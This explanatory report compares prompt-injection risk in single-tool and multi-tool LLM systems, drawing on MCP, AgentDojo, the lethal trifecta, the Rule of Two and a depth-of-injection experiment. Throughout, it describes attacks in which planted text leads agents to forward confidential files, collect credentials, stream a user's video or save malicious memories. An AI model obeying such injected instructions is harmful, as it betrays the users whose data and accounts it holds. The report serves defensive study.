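# Prompt injection in multi-tool LLM orchestrators compared with single-tool pipelines

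## Tools, orchestrators and injected instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The attacker writes text that will reach the model, and the model follows it as if it came from the user or the developer. The term dates from 2022. Since then developers have connected models to mailboxes, databases, payment systems and web browsers, so a model that follows an injected instruction can forward a file or transfer money as well as write misleading text. Some of these systems have a single tool and others have dozens. Experiments are needed to measure how much the number of tools changes the risk, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how a tool call works.

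### How a tool call works

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or an email sender. To use one, the model outputs a request, and a program runs the function. Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, *How tool use works*, describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, and the model decides when to use them.

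The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. If the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model can reply with a structured request that names the weather tool and fills in the city. The program runs the function and sends the model the whole conversation again with the result (say, "15 degrees") at the end. The cycle repeats until the model writes its reply instead of requesting another tool. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs this cycle on its own servers, so several searches may take place before the developer's program receives anything.

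The model receives the tool's description before the call and the result afterwards, but never the tool's code. Both arrive as text in its context, which is all the text available to it when it chooses its next step. Under the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the program returns the result in a message with the role "user", the same role used for the person's own typing, though a label marks the block as a tool result. The program returns error messages from a failed tool the same way.

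Connecting a model to a new application used to require custom code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, removes most of that work. According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), two of the company's engineers designed MCP, and Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024. A company that wants models to use its product publishes an MCP server, which offers a set of tools that any application with an MCP client can call. The current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), treats tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and call them on its own initiative. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

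The user's application acts as the host and opens a separate client for each server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But the host keeps the full history and combines context from all the servers, so their outputs can end up together in the same model's context.

Adding tools this way takes little effort. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in Claude's directory.

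### One tool or many

In a single-tool pipeline, the model can use one tool, usually at a fixed point in the program. In a multi-tool orchestrator, the model chooses among several tools, decides their order and passes results from one to the next. This report uses two invented systems as examples throughout.

The first is a web-page summariser. The user enters a URL, the program fetches the page, and the model writes a summary. The summariser's only tool is a reading tool, which brings content into the model's context.

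The second is an office assistant with seven tools. Four are reading tools, for email, web pages, the calendar and documents. The other three are acting tools, which change something or send data out. They send an email, share a file and make a web request. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Thursday's supplier meeting and email the agenda to everyone attending. The model looks up the meeting in the calendar, finds the agenda among the documents and sends the message, although no programmer specified that sequence in advance.

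Developers have begun to label real tools along similar lines. MCP lets a server attach hints to each tool, including whether it modifies its environment and whether it deals with outside parties. According to the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients should assume that a tool without hints can do both, and they must distrust hints from any server they do not already trust, since a hostile server can supply false ones. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a simpler scheme from Tim Kellogg, who colours a tool red if it exposes the model to untrusted instructions and blue if it takes an action that no attacker should be able to trigger. Some tools are hard to classify. Fetching a web page changes nothing, but it sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, so a web reader that accepts any address the model writes is to that extent also an acting tool.

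### The loop in symbols

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, give the orchestrator's loop a compact notation. At step $t$ the model works from a history, $h_t$, which starts with two entries and gains three more at every step:

$$h_0 = (q, o_0), \qquad h_1 = (q, o_0, a_0, f_0, o_1), \qquad \dots$$

Here $q$ is the user's task. Each $o$ is an observation, meaning whatever the model can see of its surroundings at that step, each $a$ is an action the model took, and each $f$ is the feedback that came back from a tool. From this history the model picks its next action:

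$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, m_t), \qquad a_t = (d_t, u_t) \ \text{ or } \ \mathrm{Finish}(y)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model, with $\theta$ for its weights, the numbers that training has set. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a range of possibilities, some likelier than others given the history $h_t$ and any separate memory $m_t$, such as a running summary. The action is either a tool $d_t$ with arguments $u_t$, or $\mathrm{Finish}(y)$, which ends the work with the answer $y$. If the model picked a tool, the program runs it:

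$$(f_t, s_{t+1}) \leftarrow \mathrm{Exec}(d_t, u_t; s_t)$$

The state $s_t$ is the real condition of the mailbox, the calendar and the files, most of which the model never sees. Running the tool produces feedback $f_t$ and possibly a new state $s_{t+1}$. The program then extends the history:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, f_t, o_{t+1})$$

The sign $\oplus$ means "append": the action, the feedback and the next observation join the end of the history, and the loop starts again.

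In the supplier example, $q$ is the request, $a_0$ is the calendar tool with "Thursday" as its argument, and $f_0$ is the calendar entry. Two steps later, $a_2$ is the email tool with a list of recipients, and sending the message permanently changes the state. The summariser is a degenerate case of the same loop. Its program makes the only call, so the model chooses only $y$, the wording of the summary.

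The security problem is that the feedback $f_t$ goes into the same history as the user's request $q$. The model conditions its next action on the whole history, but $h_t$ does not record who wrote which part.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. Early work mostly assumed this case, in which users persuaded a chatbot to ignore its restrictions or reveal its developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker can be someone other than the user. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads while working, and the victim is whoever asked the model to read it.

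Their paper distinguishes several routes. An attacker can leave the text on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting it. The group demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. In a case much like the summariser, Bing Chat's browser sidebar could read the open page, and instructions on the page influenced the model even when a human visitor could not see them. The paper also outlines the office assistant's problem, in which a personal assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and can send email could leak that data on an outsider's instruction. These were qualitative demonstrations on the models of early 2023, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

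A model can cause harm even without tools that take actions. Greshake and colleagues listed false summaries, suppressed sources and links to scam sites among the possible results of prompt injection, and the summariser could produce any of them. The harm then depends on whether a reader believes the summary, whereas the office assistant can cause harm without involving a reader.

Research has followed the shift towards indirect attacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 37 attack papers that appeared by October 2025, of which 20 study indirect injection and 17 study direct injection.

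### Why models do not separate instructions from data

Security engineers new to prompt injection tend to think of SQL injection, a flaw in websites that query a database in the language SQL. A vulnerable site pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, and the database runs any SQL commands in that input. The two attacks look alike because in both, a system executes something it should have treated as data.

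Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The developer fixes the structure of the query first and the visitor's input fills a slot in it afterwards, so the database cannot read the input as a command, whatever it contains. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain why this defence does not carry over to prompt injection. SQL has a formal grammar that lets a parser tell code from values. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and training teaches the model to follow instructions wherever they appear.

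In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix. The model only predicts the next token in a sequence that contains both instructions and data. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by putting markers around untrusted text and by training the model to give instructions priority over anything in the data. But the markers are more text in the same sequence, and as Wang and colleagues note, untrusted input can imitate trusted input.

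David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy: a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. For a model with tools, his worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. This describes how severe an attack could be, but leaves open whether injections succeed more often against models with more tools.

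The comparison also fails for a reason that has less to do with how models work. A website never needs to run a visitor's name as a command, but an assistant's user may want it to act on what it reads, as when someone asks it to deal with whatever a colleague has requested by email. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and fault existing benchmarks for largely leaving them out, which makes defences that simply ignore outside content look better than they are. Even if the email were perfectly labelled as data, the assistant would still have to work out which of its requests the user meant to endorse.

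### What the attacker controls

Most research on tool-using models shares a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. In Narisetty and colleagues' version, the attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel and knows how the system works, including its defences. The attacker does not control the model's weights or the enforcing code, the ordinary software that decides which actions may go ahead. The goal is to protect the integrity of the system's actions and the confidentiality of the data it can access.

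The developer's standing instructions and the user's messages count as trusted. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, emails, files, tool results, stored memory and the output of other models. Trusting the user's messages is a simplification, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge, because a user can unknowingly paste in hostile text.

An attacker can reach the summariser by putting text on a page that the user chooses to summarise, and the office assistant by emailing the user, sending a calendar invitation, sharing a document or publishing a web page that the assistant opens. None of these routes requires a password. Some studies assume the attacker has more access. Nine of the 37 papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed assume access to the model's internals, and other work assumes that the attacker runs one of the connected tools and can write its description.

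### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the system carries out the attacker's goal. Utility, which can be measured with or without a defence, is the share of legitimate tasks the system completes. The two measures should be considered together because an assistant that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero but complete no legitimate tasks.

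The best-known test bed for both is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built as a set of four simulated workplaces with dummy data. Each has its own tools, a list of user tasks (such as paying a bill stored in a file) and a list of injection tasks (such as sending money to the attacker). A security case pairs one user task with one injection task from the same workplace. The researchers place the injected text where an outsider could plausibly have put it and where the model will come across it during the user's task. Multiplying the two lists gives the number of cases in the first version:

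| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Ordinary code decides the outcome by checking the state of the simulated workplace and the model's output. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that works on the first model might also work on the judge. They report benign utility (user tasks solved without an attack), utility under attack (cases where the model solves the user's task and nothing malicious happens) and targeted attack success rate (cases where the attacker's goal is achieved).

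In 2024, the best models solved under 66% of the tasks without any attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of cases. Those scores are now out of date. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, and the researchers' explanation was that weak models often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's lack of ability as much as its resistance to injection.

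Attack success also rises with the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attack success was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Another weakness of fixed test sets is that they leave out adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the defence in place.

AgentDojo is still used regularly. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for instance, ran 13 models from six providers through all four suites. But the benchmark has no single-tool pipeline to compare with multi-tool ones, since its smallest suites have 11 tools. The suites also differ in their tasks and injections, so if attacks succeed more often in Travel than in Banking, Travel's 17 extra tools are only one of several possible reasons.

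## What changes when one model coordinates many tools

Adding tools to a system changes it in at least five ways that matter for prompt injection. Some come from the number of tools and others from how much the program lets the model decide, so a system can have some of these changes without the others.

### Five structural differences

The summariser reads outside text from one source, the page whose address the user entered. The office assistant has four reading tools, and its user has less control over what the model reads because the model may open a link in an email. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using systems, describes attackers who control content that the system might read and others who have taken over a service it relies on, such as an email account. Neither needs to be a user of the system. Some assistants, including those that Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues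 (2026) studied in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, can also start work at a scheduled time, so the model may read outside text when nobody is at the keyboard. Still, a reading tool adds an entry point only in tasks where the model uses it, so a malicious email has no effect if the model checks only the calendar.

More tools also give the model more actions to choose from. Xu and colleagues write the set of possible actions as

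$$a_t \in (\mathcal{D} \times \mathcal{U}) \cup \{\mathrm{Finish}(y)\}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of tools and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of arguments they accept. The summariser's model has only $\mathrm{Finish}(y)$, the wording of its answer. In the office assistant, $\mathcal{D}$ has seven members, and the email tool alone accepts any recipient and any text. An injected instruction can make the model do only what is in this set. Even $\mathrm{Finish}(y)$ can sometimes send data out, since an image or link in the answer can carry information to whoever runs the site it points to. But the summariser's context contains little worth stealing.

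The third difference is what accumulates in the context. In the summariser, the context holds the page, the user's request and the developer's instructions, and the work ends with the summary. In the assistant, every result stays in the history, so an email that the model opened in step 1 is still there in step 6, when the model chooses the recipients of a message. By then the history may also contain a confidential contract. Pirch and colleagues examined four assistants, including one designed with security as a main goal, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data in one context. They compare this to an operating system that fails to keep running programs apart.

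In the summariser, the program fixes the order of steps, so nothing on the page can add one. The assistant's model decides what to do next after reading each result, so a result can change the plan. Some assistants let users install "skills", which are written guides to a type of task. Pirch and colleagues warn against treating these as fixed procedures, because the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) rates systems that use tools with preset logic as moderate risk and systems that plan their own steps as high risk, based on judgement rather than measurement. Whether the model chooses the steps does not depend on the number of tools. A program could call ten tools in a fixed order, and a model with one search tool could decide what to search for and how often.

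Finally, a model that coordinates many tools has the combined permissions of all of them. The summariser can fetch public pages, which anyone can do. The assistant has the user's access to the mailbox, calendar and documents, and the model can use all of it at any step, whatever the task. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Permissions can also combine into abilities that none of them gives alone. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, gives the example of a database tool and an email tool that each comply fully with security policy. A model that uses one after the other can still send confidential records to an outsider.

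### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's classic account of what goes wrong when permissions accumulate, tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run the compiler, which translated code into a form the machine could execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also let the compiler write to its own home directory so that it could save statistics on how people used it. The same directory contained the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

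Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was relying on for a particular write. He also notes that the code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. An assistant can become unsafe in the same way. An email from a stranger can do limited damage while the model can only summarise it, but considerably more once the user connects a file-sharing tool, even though the email tool has not changed.

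Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but they couldn't give it one for the billing file because they didn't have one. This works because a programmer can specify which capability each part of the compiler uses. Programmers have no such control over a language model, because it generates every tool call from one mixed history.

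David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that had opened a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. The user's documents would be safe, but the assistant could no longer fetch the agenda for a meeting after reading a supplier's invitation to it.

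### Three factors and the size of the harm

NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk as typically a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Its method for assessing risk divides likelihood again, according to the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, into the likelihood that someone attacks and the likelihood that the attack causes harm. For prompt injection, three factors are more useful:

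$$P(\text{harm}) = m \times f \times a, \qquad \text{risk} = m \times f \times a \times L$$

Here $m$ is the chance that the model encounters injected text during a task, $f$ is the chance that it then follows that text, and $a$ is the chance that the system then has a harmful action available to carry out the instruction. $L$ is the average loss when an attack succeeds. Each factor assumes that the previous step has happened, so we can multiply them even if they are related.

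The distinction between $m$ and $f$ matters when interpreting experiments. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) counts attempts in which the model never reached the injected text separately from those in which it read the text but did not act on it. AgentDojo places its injections where the model will normally read them, so its attack success rates mostly reflect $f$ and $a$.

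An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose both systems run the same model, which follows 5% of the injected instructions it reads, and 2% of outside items contain an injection. The summariser reads one item per task, so $m$ is 0.02. The assistant reads two, so $m = 1 - (1 - 0.02)^2$, or about 0.04, if the items are independent. Suppose also that attackers plant many sorts of instructions without knowing which system will read them. The summariser can carry out only the 20% that ask for misleading text, while the assistant can carry out 90%.

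| Invented figures | Summariser | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting injected text ($m$) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Chance of following it ($f$) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a harmful action is available ($a$) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Successful attacks per 10,000 tasks | 2 | 18 |
| Average loss per successful attack ($L$) | €50 | €2,000 |
| Expected loss per 10,000 tasks | €100 | €36,000 |

With the same model, attacks on the assistant succeed nine times as often and the expected loss is 360 times as large. If the developer gives the assistant a model ten times as resistant, with $f$ at 0.005, successful attacks fall to 1.8 per 10,000 tasks, slightly fewer than in the summariser. The expected loss is still €3,600, 36 times the summariser's. Someone who compared only attack success rates would rank the assistant as the safer system.

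In practice, the factors would vary. An attacker who knows which tools the assistant has will ask only for actions it can take, which pushes $a$ towards 1. If the assistant read ten outside items per task instead of two, $m$ would rise to about 18%. The example also holds $f$ constant, but we can learn only from experiments whether a model becomes easier to mislead as it gains tools.

### Counting routes

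A rough way to compare toolsets is to count the routes from a reading tool to an acting tool within the same context. With $r$ reading tools and $c$ acting tools, there are $r \times c$ routes. The office assistant has 4 × 3 = 12, and the summariser has none because it has no acting tool.

Suppose the developer splits the assistant's tools into two groups with separate contexts. One group reads the calendar and documents and can send email, which is enough for the supplier task. The other reads email and web pages and can share files and make web requests. If no results pass between the groups, this leaves (2 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 6 pairs, half as many as before, with the same seven tools.

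The count covers possible routes, and attackers may use one constantly and ignore the rest, so going from twelve routes to six does not make a successful attack half as likely. The count is more useful for seeing what an extra tool would add. A fourth acting tool would give the undivided assistant four more routes, and a fifth reading tool would give it three. In a system that cannot act, extra reading tools would add no routes.

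Looking at tools in pairs also misses part of data theft, which usually involves a way in, a source of private data and a way out. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a study of MCP servers, distinguishes tools that take in outside text, tools that read private data and tools that can send text to an outside address. Each type supports a different phase of the attack, and one tool can belong to more than one type.

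### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. In a system with all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that get the model to retrieve private data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

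Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers found such attacks, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data could leave. These fixes reduced the factor $a$ but left $f$ unchanged. Users who combine tools from different sources over MCP have no vendor to make such fixes. New cases kept appearing. Later in 2025, Willison (2025) reported that the security firm PromptArmor had used a web page to make Google's coding tool Antigravity collect credentials from the user's files and send them out through a browser.

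Dividing the office assistant's tools into two groups halved the routes, but each group still has the trifecta and therefore the risk of theft. In the first group, outsiders can send calendar invitations, the documents are private, and the model can send email. In the second, the mailbox holds private messages and accepts mail from strangers, and the model can send web requests to any address.

The trifecta covers only stolen data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers attacks that change or destroy something. Willison's trifecta was one inspiration for it, and another was Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

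- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three and the agent cannot start a new session with a fresh context, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that reads a spam message containing instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data. To restrict C, the developer can limit new emails to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. Each option blocks the attack at a different point but has a drawback for the user. For instance, an assistant that ignores unknown senders can't help much with a busy inbox.

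The two frameworks agree on most combinations but not all:

| What the system combines | Example | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content and private data | Assistant that reads email and answers only its user | Incomplete | Lower risk (AB) |
| Untrusted content and outside requests | Research browser with no saved logins | Incomplete | Lower risk (AC) |
| Private data and actions | Coding agent that reads only vetted sources | Incomplete | Lower risk (BC) |
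| Untrusted content, sensitive files and deletion, with no way to send data out | File organiser that reads strangers' documents | Incomplete | Needs supervision (ABC) |
| Untrusted content, private data and a way to send it out | Office assistant | Complete | Needs supervision (ABC) |

Meta's original diagram labelled the two-property combinations "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the rule for covering what his trifecta left out, but objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things could do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an AC agent can change only things that don't affect its user's security, such as the contents of a sandbox. The exchange led Meta to change the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but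 it means the rule depends on the developer correctly judging what counts as sensitive.

Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. A user may approve a warning without reading it, and the rule does not cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. The summariser easily satisfies the rule because it has only property A, but its summary can still mislead the reader.

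### Hard cases

A command shell is a single tool that runs whatever command the model writes. One command can read a private file, another can download a web page and a third can upload a folder, so the variety is in the arguments, $\mathcal{U}$, rather than in the set of tools, $\mathcal{D}$, as it is for the office assistant. Dehghantanha describes a coding assistant that has web access and a shell and sets up a popular software project for its user. An instruction planted in the project's documentation leads the assistant to download and run a hostile program. A browser logged in to the user's accounts is almost as powerful as a shell, since it can read any page and submit any form. Meta's research assistant also uses a browser, but in a restricted sandbox with no saved logins, and Meta classes it as AC. The difference in risk between these two systems comes from what the browser can reach.

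A mailbox tool that both reads and sends is another single tool with all three of Meta's properties. It takes in text from strangers, has access to private correspondence and can send that correspondence to anyone. The count of pairs includes this case only if the tool is treated as both a reader and an actor, with a route from the tool to itself. Splitting it into a reading tool and a sending tool would double the number of tools without changing what an attacker could do.

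The number of tools counted in an attack can be arbitrary. In an attack involving GitHub's MCP server, an attacker could post text in a public project, and a model connected to the server could read it, open the user's private projects and publish their contents. Willison describes this as one tool that mixed all three parts of the trifecta. *MCP-38* describes what appears to be the same incident as a chain of two tools, a file reader and a network tool.

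The opposite case is an orchestrator with many tools that only read public data, such as a travel guide with twenty tools for train times, weather forecasts, museum opening hours and so on. Untrusted text could enter through any of them, so injections may well reach the model more often than they reach the summariser. But none of the tools can act, so the number of pairs is zero and the worst likely result is bad travel advice. This assumes that each tool contacts a fixed address. Otherwise, an injection could make the model send whatever the user had typed, including a passport number, to an attacker.

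It also matters that the data is public, because a tool that only reads can still expose secrets. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks, in which one tool changes the network's configuration and another reads its layout, which is sensitive. In attacks aimed at exposing sensitive information, blocking the configuration tool left the rate of unsafe actions at 100%, the same as with no defence. A policy check that covered sensitive reads as well as changes reduced it to zero. These percentages come from few cases, since the undefended agent had only 12 failures of this type, compared with 186 involving configuration changes. But the gap in protection does not depend on the exact rate, because blocking the configuration tool does not restrict reads.

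What tools can do together matters more than how many there are. The travel guide has the most tools of these systems, but an attacker could achieve the least with it and the most with the shell and the mailbox, which have the fewest. The number of tools has an indirect effect, since each tool that a user adds may complete a dangerous combination. For example, connecting the user's mailbox to the travel guide would increase its risk more than the first twenty tools did.

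## How an injected instruction moves through a chain of tool calls

Suppose an attacker sent the calendar invitation for Thursday's meeting in the office assistant's supplier task, and its description field contains an instruction to send confidential documents to an outside address. To do harm, the instruction has to reach the model, stay in the context, change something the model chooses and get past any checks the program makes before acting. A developer can stop it at any of these points.

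### From tool result to action

The instruction enters when the calendar tool returns the meeting as feedback $f_0$. The simplest control is for the tool to return only the time and attendees, which are all the assistant needs, and omit the description that contains the instruction. Some developers also filter incoming text for injected instructions. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, rate such filters as easy to add but probabilistic, and as needing constant updates when attackers change their methods. Injected instructions usually arrive in tool results, but an attacker who runs a connected tool can also put them in the tool's description.

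The text stays in the history, so the model may ignore the instruction while it looks for the agenda but follow it when it writes the email. A program can prevent this by keeping the fields it needs and deleting the rest of the result before the model's next step. Some systems have a model summarise a long history, but this is less reliable protection because the summary may repeat the instruction.

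An attacker can also delay an injected instruction until a later turn, because the text stays in the model's context. Brodt and colleagues describe a 2025 attack on Google Assistant, *Invitation Is All You Need*, in which a calendar invitation contained instructions to wait for an ordinary reply from the user. When the user typed that reply, the assistant opened a Zoom link and streamed the user's video. The delay gets around a defence called plan-then-execute, in which the model makes its plan before it reads any outside content. When the user replies, the model makes a new plan with the injected text already in its context.

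When the instruction does affect a choice, it can add a call or alter one. The model might share a file nobody asked it to share, or add a recipient to an email it was already going to send. Plan-then-execute blocks the extra call, but Brodt and colleagues point out that untrusted content can still influence the arguments of planned calls. This is hard to avoid in the supplier task because the recipients are supposed to come from the calendar entry, and a rule that no tool result may affect an argument would stop the assistant from doing its job. Training the model to disregard instructions in data makes both problems less likely but doesn't rule them out.

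The last opportunity to stop the attack comes after the model requests the email and before the program sends it. Ordinary code can compare the recipients with the user's contacts, refuse to attach a confidential file, or show the user the draft. Once the program sends the email, no later step can recall it. Monitoring may still reveal the theft. For example, a company can place unique markers called canary tokens in sensitive data to detect when someone accesses or transmits them.

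An instruction on a web page goes through the same sequence faster in the summariser, where the model reads the page, makes one choice and produces text for a human. In the office assistant, the same instruction can affect several choices, and the developer can intervene at several points.

### Saved memory and later sessions

The history normally disappears when a session ends, but the state $s_t$, which includes the mailbox, calendar and files, lasts longer. So does the memory $m_t$, if the assistant has one. Xu and colleagues define memory so that the system can update it from the previous memory and the current history, which means text that a stranger planted in the history can influence what the assistant saves.

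Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence that correspond to these two places. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the instruction sits in an email or document and takes effect again only when a tool returns that item. The supplier's invitation would take effect again each time the assistant checked that Thursday. In retrieval-independent persistence, the instruction is stored in the assistant's memory, which the program adds to every new conversation whatever the user asks.

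Johann Rehberger's ZombAI attack on ChatGPT, from October 2024, was of the second kind. ChatGPT opened a web page that contained instructions to save a new memory. In later conversations, that memory led ChatGPT to fetch further instructions from a public page, which the attacker could edit to change what ChatGPT did without reaching the user again. Brodt and colleagues found only two attacks in their collection that achieved this kind of continuing control through prompts alone.

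Saved memory increases the risk even when the model usually resists, because the model reads a saved instruction in every session. If the model follows 5% of the injected instructions it reads, the invented figure from the previous section, the chance that it follows a saved one at least once in 20 independent sessions is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. But a model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again, so the true figure could be much lower, though not lower than the 5% for a single reading.

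The most direct control is to require the user's approval before saving a memory. A program can also block all saves while untrusted content is in the context, but this loses some things the user wanted it to remember. Resetting the memory regularly limits how long an attack lasts, though Brodt and colleagues judge that it greatly reduces usability. None of these controls removes a malicious email from the mailbox. To handle such emails, the program has to filter stored content when it arrives or each time a tool retrieves it.

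A single-tool pipeline can also retain an injected instruction if it has memory. A summariser that remembered its user's preferences could carry an instruction from one page to the next, while an office assistant with no memory would lose anything not stored in the user's own data. In an orchestrator, memory also lets an instruction pass between tools that never run in the same session, so an instruction that enters through the web reader on Monday can affect an email on Friday.

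### Does a later injection work less well?

An injected instruction might have less effect if the model reads it late in a task. Rashidi tested this in May 2026 with 20 scenarios, four each for stealing calendar data, redirecting email, stealing files, gaining extra permissions and deleting data. Each scenario had a planned chain of three tool calls, such as searching for a file, reading it and writing a note. In each trial, Rashidi added attack text to the tool result at one step. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a call to a tool that takes actions.

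The main model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Rashidi ran each scenario once with the text at each of five steps:

| Step with the planted text | Attack success in 20 trials | Trials that finished before reaching it | Success among trials that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| 2 | 20% | 13 | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| 3 | 10% | 13 | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 4 | 0% | 16 | 0 of 4 |
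| 5 | 0% | 19 | 0 of 1 |

The fall from 60% to 0% occurred mostly because the model never read the text placed later, so it is weak evidence that such text is much less dangerous. In one scenario, the user asked which meetings were scheduled that week. When the attack text was in the calendar result, the model emailed the attacker. When Rashidi moved the text to the next tool, a contact lookup, the model answered from the calendar and never looked up any contacts.

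Rashidi's success rate is the product of the chance of reaching the text and the chance of then acting on it, which are roughly $m$ and $f$ in the earlier formula:

$$0.90 \times 0.67 = 0.60, \qquad 0.35 \times 0.57 = 0.20, \qquad 0.35 \times 0.29 = 0.10$$

Between steps one and two, the share of trials that reached the injected text fell by more than half, while the rate at which the model followed it once reached fell by about a seventh. If all 20 trials had reached the text at step two and followed it at the observed rate, the attack would have succeeded in 57% instead of 20%. The zeros at steps four and five mean even less, because every planned chain ended at step three. The model could reach those later steps only by making calls the task did not need, which happened in five of 40 trials.

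The second factor did fall at step three, and Rashidi suggests that ordinary results from earlier tools may make a model less receptive to a stray instruction. The evidence for this is weak. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7, so chance could easily explain it. The trials that reached step three also came from tasks that took longer to finish, which may differ in other ways. In addition, a bug prevented Rashidi's program from delivering the text at five combinations of scenario and step.

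The task affects how often an attack succeeds at each step. File theft succeeded in two of four file scenarios at step one and three of four at step two, because the model had to open the file before it could summarise it. Rashidi recommends filtering at least the first tool result, where 12 of the 18 successes occurred, and the second as well for tasks that involve files. But the tests placed the injected text equally often at each step, whereas an attacker who knew that an assistant filtered only the first result would put the text somewhere else.

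Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, had an attack success rate of 0% at every step. When the injected text was at step one, Haiku answered without calling any tool in nine of 20 trials, so those trials did not test its resistance. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but did not follow the text. Zero successes in 11 trials is encouraging, but applying Rashidi's confidence interval method gives an upper limit of about 26%. The later steps provide almost no evidence about Haiku, since only six of its 120 runs made more than two tool calls.

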